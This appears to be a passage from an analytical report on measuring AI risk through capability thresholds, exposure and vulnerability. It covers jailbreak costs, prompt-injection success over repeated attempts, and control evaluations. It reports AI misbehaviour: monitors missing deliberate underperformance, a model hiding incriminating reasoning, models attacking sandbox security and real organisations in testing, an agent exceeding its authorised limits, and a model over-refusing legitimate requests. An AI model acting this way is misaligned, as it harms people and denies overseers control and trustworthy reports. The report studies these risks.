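If k is 5, the safeguards have to prevent at least 80% of the harm to keep the risk from rising. The risk halves if they prevent 90% and rises to 2.5 times its original level if they prevent only 50%, but the company would announce the same threshold crossing in both cases.

A count of threshold crossings cannot show progress on safety, because each developer's most capable model tends to surpass the last. The count goes up even in a year when protection improves faster than capability. A crossing is a useful indicator of safety only when compared with the state of the safeguards, and there are at least three ways to make that comparison.

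### Distance to the next threshold

The simplest is to ask how far the best current model is from the next threshold. If a model's score x grows at a steady rate g and the threshold is T, the time left is

ln(T/x) / g.

One of Anthropic's tests suits this formula because its threshold is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of AI development. Suppose AI made a company's research 1.2 times as fast six months ago and makes it 1.4 times as fast today. If that factor kept growing by the same percentage, it would reach 2 in about 14 months. If the safeguards the company needs would take 18 months to build, they would be ready about four months too late.

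Few thresholds come with a scale like this. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that its measures do not show a sustained doubling, but it does not give the current factor. In 2025, OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels beneath High. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, describes this as a loss because the levels had shown roughly how dangerous each model was. Tests also have a maximum score, so once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, that test could not measure how much further Astra's ability went.

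A longer distance to a threshold isn't necessarily good news, since a company can lengthen it by raising the threshold. The measure is most useful as an estimate of the time left to prepare.

### Lead time

The second measure is the lead time, which runs from when the safeguards are ready to when the threshold is crossed. It is positive if the safeguards come first. Lead times that increase over successive crossings would be good evidence that protection was catching up with capability.

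Whether Astra's safeguards were ready before it crossed the Critical threshold depends on which date counts as the crossing. On 1 September, two days before Astra's release, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient to release the model. But a Critical model also needs protection during development, and OpenAI already suspected on 7 August that Astra was Critical. That day it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting on 18 August. Astra's large training run resumed on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

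By this measure, the development safeguards were at least 21 days late, and probably more, because Astra must have acquired its abilities before the tests revealed them. The company paused work in the meantime, which was much less worrying than three weeks of training without safeguards. Reports of lead time should therefore include what the company did while it waited.

Companies seldom publish the date when a safeguard is ready. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an exception. The company's deadline was 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards, at least as good as the outside testers it pays. It finished on 6 October 2026, 87 days early. If Anthropic later announces that a model has reached CB-2, outsiders will be able to calculate the lead time for this preparation.

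### The share of crossings with safeguards in place

The third measure is the share of threshold crossings at which the required safeguards were in place. Of the three, it comes closest to measuring whether companies do what they promised.

OpenAI's record since July 2025 would be three out of three if one accepts its own assessments and counts from the date of release. If one counts from the date when OpenAI suspected a threshold had been crossed, Astra fails and the score is at best two out of three. Three cases are too few for even a perfect score to mean much. A company that failed to have its safeguards in place on time in 63% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of scoring three out of three.

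The measure also assumes that the company set its requirements before its model crossed the threshold, since a company that sets them during the crossing is unlikely to fail them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, observes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. It also says only that a model rated High in cybersecurity "probably" needed protection against its own misbehaviour when OpenAI used it widely inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the Critical thresholds.

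A yes-or-no score doesn't show how strong the safeguards are, so they need separate tests. For example, in OpenAI's test of attempts to get around Astra's cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so about one in twelve succeeded.

All three measures are reliable only if the tests detect when a model crosses the threshold, the threshold stays fixed, and capability is the part of the hazard that matters.

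### Whether the tests are valid

The best check on the biology thresholds is to test whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Of the participants who could use AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of success or cutting it by more than three-quarters. The trial would have needed about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

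The trial weakens the inference from written tests to laboratory skill. A model can answer questions about an experiment very well and still be of little use to someone who cannot keep cells alive. The trial does not show that OpenAI's High designation of July 2025 was mistaken. OpenAI made the designation as a precaution, and its definition compares a model with the tools of 2021, while the control group had the internet of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, which are much more capable, so it is unclear how far the result still applies.

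Tests may also underestimate a model's capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon recognises that it is being tested much more often than its predecessors did, and a model that recognises a test could behave differently in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed Astra to do badly on purpose and their monitors failed to notice. There is no sign that Astra does this unprompted, but a low score is less reassuring when testers know they could miss deliberate failure.

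### When thresholds move

The date of a precautionary designation marks when a developer lost confidence that its model was below the threshold. The model may cross the threshold months later, or never. Acting early is sensible because a missed crossing could do far more harm than a false alarm. But the dates reflect each company's caution as well as its models' abilities, so a more cautious company will appear to have more dangerous models.

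The definitions change too. In 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold for weapons was the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It rewrote its policy in 2026 and has since revised the new version. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons had covered any model that could significantly help people planning an attack. After the revision, it covered only models that could substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross and criticises the company for calling the change a clarification.

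Anthropic's argument for the change is that if a shortage of top experts is what stops people from developing new weapons, testing whether a model can replace those experts measures the danger directly. Mowshowitz replies that there are many other obstacles, and that a model which lowered several of them could be dangerous without replacing anybody. His objection seems right unless Anthropic can show that expertise is the only serious bottleneck. Either way, Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 cannot be compared directly with judgements under the older wording. Anthropic could make them comparable by assessing at least one model under both definitions, much as statistical offices do when they change how they measure inflation.

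The same rewrite weakened the link between thresholds and action. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic dropped a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, arguing that keeping it while competitors went ahead would not make the world safer. A threshold without a fixed consequence can still inform the public, but the share of threshold crossings where the required safeguards were in place means less if the company can decide to proceed without them.

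Companies also add and remove whole risk categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. A persuasive model could now cross a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework, while OpenAI's no longer has one for persuasion.

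### Capability without propensity

Capability thresholds don't measure the other part of the hazard, a model's propensity to cause harm. This omission matters a great deal when the threat is the model acting on its own, but less when the threat is a criminal using a chatbot, because the criminal supplies the intent.

Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, but in two tests it was less inclined to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, the High model before it. In the first, OpenAI gave both models very hard cyber tasks in a simulated setting and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the second, a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. No model that OpenAI had designated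 Critical took part in the July 2026 attack on another company.

Some of the fall in flags could reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see, because monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. The 56% result is more convincing because it is based on attempted actions.

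Developers act on propensity even though their main thresholds leave it out. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic assesses the risk from misaligned models separately, and in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after several incidents in cyber evaluations. The EU's code of practice allows companies to include propensity when defining risk tiers. This would make sense for any threshold that concerns a model acting on its own, although propensity is harder to measure than capability because it can change with the situation.

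### The case for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from an explicit limit on harm. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to damage, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose society will accept 10 extra expected deaths a year from AI-assisted biological attacks. If 200 people a year would attempt one and a successful attack would kill 10,000, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most

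10 / (200 × 10,000) = 5 in a million.

If safeguards stop nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the limit rises to 50 in a million. The capability threshold should be the point where the model could give that much help.

This approach makes a company's priorities visible. Without a common unit such as expected deaths, a company might tolerate a hundred times more risk in biology than in cybersecurity and not notice. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that a profitable model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready. If a cheaper or better safeguard appears, the company can switch to it as long as the risk stays below the limit.

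The example also illustrates the main objection to risk thresholds, which is that risk is hard to estimate reliably. Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, and no laboratory trial could detect a change of 5 in a million. A company under pressure could choose assumptions that produce a low estimate. There is also no agreement on how many deaths would be acceptable in return for the benefits of AI, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide. They conclude that risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds, but that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve. This is a reasonable compromise, because to build even a rough risk model, a company has to state assumptions that a capability threshold alone would leave unstated.

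### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more basic objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that a model's safety depends on who uses it, for what, and with which defences around it. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link, can have the same text as an honest business message. The sender adds the link after the model has written the text, so the model has no information about it. They therefore want more of the protection to come from outside the model, for example from email filters.

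Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to vetted people and organisations. Because their underlying capability is identical, any difference in risk must come from the safeguards and the users. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both accept that such factors are crucial.

Defenders of thresholds reply that only thresholds allow action before release. Incident counts and harm per use can be measured only once people are using the model, and by then it may have done serious damage. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall them. For example, early testing allowed OpenAI to decide on 7 August to stop some of its work on Astra, before the public had access to the model.

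The word "only" is too strong, however, because before release a developer can also limit who gets access and give software makers time to repair the flaws a model has found. A threshold was also not the sole cause of OpenAI's caution that summer. The company paused training for two weeks after the July attack, which its own agents had caused during testing.

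## Exposure of people and systems to AI

A company can test a model against a capability threshold before connecting it to anything, but the damage the model could do afterwards depends partly on its exposure, which can grow even if the model doesn't change. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that its "dots", agents that run continuously, were now available on ChatGPT's $20-a-month plan. With permission, dots can sign in to a customer's accounts on other websites, and in the United States they can pay for purchases once the customer confirms. A change like this puts more accounts within reach of an AI system, even if the model is no more capable and ChatGPT gains no new users.

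Exposure has at least four parts: how many people use a system, how many decisions it shapes, what it may do without approval, and which critical systems it can reach. Suppose 50 loan officers at a bank use AI to assess 100,000 applications a year. The system has few users but shapes many decisions. If the officers stop reviewing small loans, the system decides those applications without approval, though the numbers of users and decisions stay the same. If the bank then links it to the payment network, a fault could spread well beyond the loan department.

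### Users and firms

User numbers are the easiest measure of exposure to find. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them on paid plans. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's earlier figures by date, starting with 100 million in November 2023. The number of weekly users therefore grew twelvefold in about three years.

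A count of weekly users gives someone who asks one question a week the same weight as someone who works with the system all day. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The period counted also changes between announcements, so growth can be easy to miss. OpenAI announced a billion monthly users in June 2026 and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, a billion weekly users in August.

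The best American source on business use of AI is a government survey published every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts the figure at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the question has changed. The survey used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The reported adoption rate rose from around 9% in the middle of 2025 to about 18% at the end of the year, but some of the increase came from the new wording.

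Estimates of AI use depend on the unit counted as much as on the wording of the question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. An official estimating how many companies a faulty model could disrupt needs the unweighted share of firms, while the survey of individuals is more useful to an official worried about workers pasting confidential files into chatbots.

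### Decisions

Nobody has a comparable count of the decisions that AI influences. Mengesha and colleagues found that the number of automated decisions is rarely known, even for a single system. The closest figures cover what people ask AI about. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, and that over the past year its users have moved into health and finance questions. It has not given the source of the Google figure or the period that figure covers.

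Surveys can at least identify the decisions that AI might influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, which implies that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In another survey, of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so every day. These figures count users without measuring how much AI influenced them, so a voter who asked a chatbot when the polls closed counts the same as one who changed sides because of its answer.

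### What agents may do without approval

The most detailed study of permissions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code sessions and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by software that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single request by a model to do something outside the conversation, such as running a program or sending a message.

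By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, where people can test the result and usually undo it. It would work less well for payments, because interrupting the agent after it has sent the money does little good.

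The comparison is between groups of users, not dates, and the average for all users could move the other way over time. Suppose new users and experienced users each run 500 sessions a month, and new users switch approval off in 20% of theirs while experienced users do so in 40%. Approval is then off in 300 of 1,000 sessions, or 30%. If the new users' sessions triple, it is off in 500 of 2,000, or 25%. The average has fallen even though nobody has become more cautious and the number of sessions without approval has risen by two-thirds. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so an average over that period could easily mislead.

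An average would also have missed the growth in long unsupervised work. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026.

In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. A Claude model made all these classifications. Anthropic checked them and found that the model sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved, so 73% is an upper bound. The company also couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. The total number of irreversible actions can increase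 greatly even if their share stays at 0.8%.

### Tools and critical systems

An AI agent can only act through the tools people give it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute counted 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read information, those that analyse it, and those that act on the outside world, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

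| | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |

The shift towards action is large enough that it would remain even with a good deal of misclassification. But downloads measure installations rather than use, and many installations are probably developers trying something out. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and the study leaves out private tools and the ready-made connections inside products such as ChatGPT. About 90% of downloads were for software development, so the results are much more informative about that field than about other settings, such as hospitals.

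Public tools have one advantage as an indicator: they can appear early. An unofficial tool that let agents use Google Calendar came out in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own version to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. This advantage may not last. A general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser, can order groceries or empty a bank account, so as these tools spread, it becomes harder to tell from a list of tools what agents are doing.

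Connections to critical systems are harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute sorted over 1,000 finance-related servers into five levels of autonomy. From December 2024 to July 2025, servers that let an agent carry out transactions made up a growing share of new releases, with the sharpest rise in the final month. Stein's later count of payment servers, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, shows a similar trend.

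Both studies measure possible connections. The institute did not check whether the servers worked as their publishers claimed, and neither study can show that a particular bank uses one. Stein suggests that financial regulators should track agents' share of transactions, how concentrated those transactions are in one market or hour, and whether agents tend to act alike. These measures would capture actual exposure, and the last two would also help show whether a single fault could cause many bad transactions at once.

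### Why user numbers mislead

The number of users can be a poor measure of how much is at stake. If ten million people ask a chatbot for recipes and one thousand agents can move money for companies, counting users gives the recipes 10,000 times as much weight, even though the agents could do more harm.

A better comparison gives each group a weight for authority and a weight for possible loss. Let n be the number of users or agents, a the system's authority (from 0, when a person makes every decision, to 1, when the system acts alone), and L the most that one user or agent could plausibly lose. The exposure score is

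n × a × L.

A recipe is only advice, so we give it an authority of 0.01, and we assume a loss of $100 for spoilt food and a day's illness. The payment agents act on their own, so their authority is 1, and each can move $100,000.

| Assumption | Recipe users | Payment agents | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of users or agents only | 10 million | 1,000 | Recipes |
| Weights as above | $10 million | $100 million | Agents |
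| Each agent can move at most $5,000 | $10 million | $5 million | Recipes |
| A person approves 19 payments in 20 | $10 million | $5 million | Recipes |
| A bad recipe can cost $2,000 | $200 million | $100 million | Recipes |

The third and fourth rows describe real differences between companies, since a spending limit or an approval step reduces what a faulty agent can reach. In the last row the chatbot is unchanged, but the analyst has decided to take allergic reactions more seriously. A single exposure score therefore mixes the analyst's judgements with the data. It would be better to publish n, a and L separately and report whether the ranking holds under several plausible sets of weights. In this example it doesn't, because the ranking depends on the spending limits and on how much harm a recipe can do.

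The score also counts a hundred small losses the same as one large loss, although agents that share a model could all fail at once. The recipe users may also share a model, but each still decides whether to cook the dish. The score measures what is at stake rather than the risk, because it leaves out how often the system fails and how well people can recover.

### Exposure inside the developer

Market figures count a model's users only from its release, but the developer's staff and agents may have been working with it for months before then. OpenAI was testing the agents behind the July 2026 attack, so no count of customers would have included them.

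Agents that AI companies use internally may be few compared with those the public uses, but they can have far more authority. Some write the code that trains the next model, and a fault in that code could affect every customer who later uses the model. Internal agents might also have access to a model's weights or to unfinished safeguards.

Anthropic reported that between August and December 2025, the average number of times its staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that the agent needed less help, but staff may also have intervened less because they trusted it more, and the average alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

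Testing in a sealed environment reduces this kind of exposure, though perhaps by less than testers expect. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in one. Despite the institute's first attempts to prevent it, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The institute later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

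A developer could report internal exposure without revealing much about its products. Useful figures would be the largest number of agents running at once, the share of agents that can reach the internet, the share that can change training code, and the share of agent actions that no person approves. Outsiders would then know whether internal exposure was growing before a model had any customers.

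### Whether less exposure means more safety

If exposure multiplies harm, as in the risk equation, then reducing it should make people safer. This is true if people who stop using an AI system put nothing harmful in its place. Usually they do something else, and that carries a risk too. If h is the harm per use of the AI system and h₀ is the harm per use of the alternative, then stopping N uses reduces total harm by

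N × (h − h₀).

Reducing exposure to AI increases total harm whenever the alternative is more dangerous. For example, taking driverless taxis off the road would probably increase injuries, based on the evidence from Waymo.

The UK AI Security Institute ran an experiment in which some people researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to almost exactly the same extent. If this result holds more widely, stopping chatbots from answering election questions would leave voters no better informed. The institute warns that other studies have found otherwise.

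Removing access suddenly can also do harm. The institute examined posts in an online community for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times its usual hourly rate, and many posts during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness. People complain when any popular service fails, so the number of posts is weak evidence of harm. The symptoms are more worrying. They suggest that users suffered when they lost access, but also that the product had made some of them dependent. Less exposure might therefore be better for these users in the long run, even if cutting it off suddenly is not.

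Some exposure comes from using AI for protection. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described using frontier models to search its own research platform for security mistakes. The models needed access to the platform to check it, so this work increased the institute's exposure while helping to protect it. Protective uses should still count towards total exposure, because an agent with wide access could do just as much accidental damage whatever its purpose. But analysts should list them separately, because otherwise a company could improve its score by switching off its defences.

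The clearest case for cutting exposure is access that brings no benefit. An agent that summarises a calendar doesn't need to delete entries, so the user loses nothing if it can't. A company could measure such access as the share of its agents' permissions that they haven't used in the past three months. Unlike total exposure, that share should nearly always be as low as possible, although a few rarely needed permissions, such as one for restoring a backup, are worth keeping.

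### Who holds the data

The data needed to measure exposure exist, but they are split among AI developers, their customers and third parties such as banks, and none of them can measure it all alone. OpenAI and Anthropic can count their users and tool calls, but Anthropic acknowledges that it sees little of the systems its customers build and cannot reliably link separate calls into one piece of work. The customer knows what the agent is allowed to do. A bank sees the resulting payment but may not know that an agent made it.

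Outsiders depend on the usage data that companies choose to release. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on Signals, the company's published data on ChatGPT use. Signals covers individual plans, from free to Pro, but not business accounts, where an agent is more likely to have access to a company's systems.

AI companies appear to be disclosing less about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they reveal, and Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores were low for training data, computing resources and "downstream impact", meaning what happens once people use a model. Information on downstream impact matters most for measuring exposure. Without it, researchers have to rely on substitutes such as surveys and download counts,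 and they cannot check these for errors against the companies' own records.

The index measures only disclosure, so its fall does not show that exposure rose or that models became less safe. A lower average also does not prove that any particular company became more secretive. If ten companies each kept a score of 58 and eight newcomers each scored 17.5, the average would fall to 40 without any company disclosing less. Tougher questions would also lower the average. The fairest comparison would use only companies scored in both years, on questions that stayed the same. For researchers measuring the whole industry's exposure, however, a secretive newcomer is as much of a problem as an established company that stops publishing, because either leaves a gap in the total.

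Laws on incident reporting will not fill these gaps, because reports of harm leave out the uses that went well. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform after sale, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to analyse the data. One company could comply by counting users and another by counting tool calls, and a regulator could not add their figures together. A standard form that recorded the number of agents, their permissions, and the number of irreversible actions they took without approval would be more useful than announcements of weekly user numbers.

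## Vulnerability of AI systems and their surroundings

Vulnerability, the last factor in the risk equation, is why two companies can give the same agent the same permissions and still lose very different amounts when it fails. It depends partly on whether the AI system's safeguards stop an attacker or catch a mistake, and partly on whether the organisations and people around the system can recover from its failures.

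Suppose a company's agent pays 50,000 invoices a year and sends 20 of the payments, at $10,000 each, to the wrong account. Staff check the payments at the end of each month, when the bank can recover only a tenth of the money, so the company loses $180,000 a year. If staff instead check every morning, when the bank can still recover four-fifths, the annual loss falls to $40,000. The earlier checks reduce the company's vulnerability. The hazard is unchanged because the agent makes as many mistakes as before, and the exposure is unchanged because it pays the same invoices with the same permissions.

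### How hard a safeguard is to defeat

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs to detect dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will read and follow them. Testers can limit attackers to a set amount of effort and record how often attacks succeed, or record how much time or money a successful attack takes.

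The UK AI Security Institute measured how long experts needed to find universal jailbreaks in two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The jailbreaks had to extract answers about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system and more than 7 hours to defeat the later one, about 40 times as long.

The 10 minutes don't include the time it took to invent the technique, which was already public. The testers had to invent a new one for the later system. If somebody published it, the time needed to defeat that system could fall to minutes until the developer repaired the flaw. Two systems are also too few to show a trend across the industry. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and it often needed much less time for harmful requests outside biology.

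*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts built automatically from known techniques. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 would cost an estimated $58 across all the domains tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in either would cost more than $14,000.

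An attacker who fails to jailbreak one model can try another, so the public's safety depends more on the weakest model than on the average. If the two strongest models became twice as hard to jailbreak, the attacker could still jailbreak Grok for $58. This matters only if Grok is capable enough to help with the attack, which the price doesn't measure. The prices are also for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little skill. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

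Any measure of a model's resistance to misuse should be accompanied by a measure of how often it refuses legitimate requests, since a model that refused everything would be impossible to misuse but also useless. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

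### What persistence does

A low success rate can be misleading because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A single-attempt score therefore understates how vulnerable a system is to a persistent attacker.

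Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with prompt-injection results for four Claude models. The results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Actual success |
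|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Repetition helped the attacker every time, but less than the formula predicts, probably because the tests mix easy targets with hard ones. If an attack never works in half of the scenarios and works 2% of the time in the other half, its average success rate is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios.

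The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers had a 57.1% success rate by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards switched on. A company assessing its agent's vulnerability therefore needs a figure for the setting in which it uses the agent.

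Few developers publish enough to work this out. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Meta's Llama models, and found that only Anthropic reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection test. Even a published success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an attacker who adapts to the defences as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If 1% is the chance of success after 100 attempts, the defence is strong, but if it is the chance on each attempt, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed.

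One attempt can also reach many victims. If 100,000 agents read a web page with hidden instructions and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying, the attacker can expect to hijack 200 of them. Agents that run the same model tend to fail together, so the actual number could be close to zero or far above 200.

### Time to detect and repair

Once a safeguard has failed, the damage depends on how long the failure lasts. Detection time runs from the start of the failure until someone notices it, and repair time runs from then until it is fixed. If harm builds up at a steady rate, total harm is that rate multiplied by the sum of the two times. For example, if an agent leaks 50 customer records an hour, and the leak takes 48 hours to detect and another 12 to fix, it exposes 3,000 records in total. Halving the detection time would keep 1,200 of those records from leaking, while halving the repair time would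 protect 300.

Fast detection also limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each failed attempt and banning the attacker. With p for the chance of success and d for the chance of detection, the probability that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)d) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1),

or about 9%. Without detection, success would be nearly certain in the end. The calculation assumes that the ban works, so a developer that lets banned users open new accounts gains much less.

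Averages of past detection times can mislead because they leave out failures that nobody has found. Suppose a company has found 10 failures, after an average of 5 days. It installs a better monitor, which finds 5 more that had each gone unnoticed for 200 days. The average detection time rises from 5 days to 70, although the company has become better at detection.

A company can avoid this problem by planting harmless faults at random times and measuring how long its staff take to find them. Because it knows about every planted fault, it can count the ones they miss. Control evaluations apply a similar idea to AI systems that might work against their developers. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* compares them to a bank's precautions against dishonest tellers. Human testers, often with help from AI, devise ways for a model to defeat its safeguards,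 and researchers check whether the model could carry them out. Lawrence Chan of METR considered tests of such safeguards rudimentary and unstandardised when the article was written, apparently in early 2025.

No AI developer appears to publish its usual detection or repair times. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the improvement in safeguards partly to faster repair of universal jailbreaks, but does not say how long repairs take. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't repair copies that other people already have. Users can also remove these models' trained refusals cheaply and switch off any separate monitors.

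### How society adapts

When developers cannot fix or withdraw a dangerous model, protection has to come from its surroundings. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. They expect adaptation to become more important as training gets cheaper and more people can build powerful models. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the cost.

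They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails and let fewer people open sensitive files (defence), or keep misleading documents among the real ones so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). In the risk equation, avoidance mostly reduces exposure, while defence and remedy reduce vulnerability.

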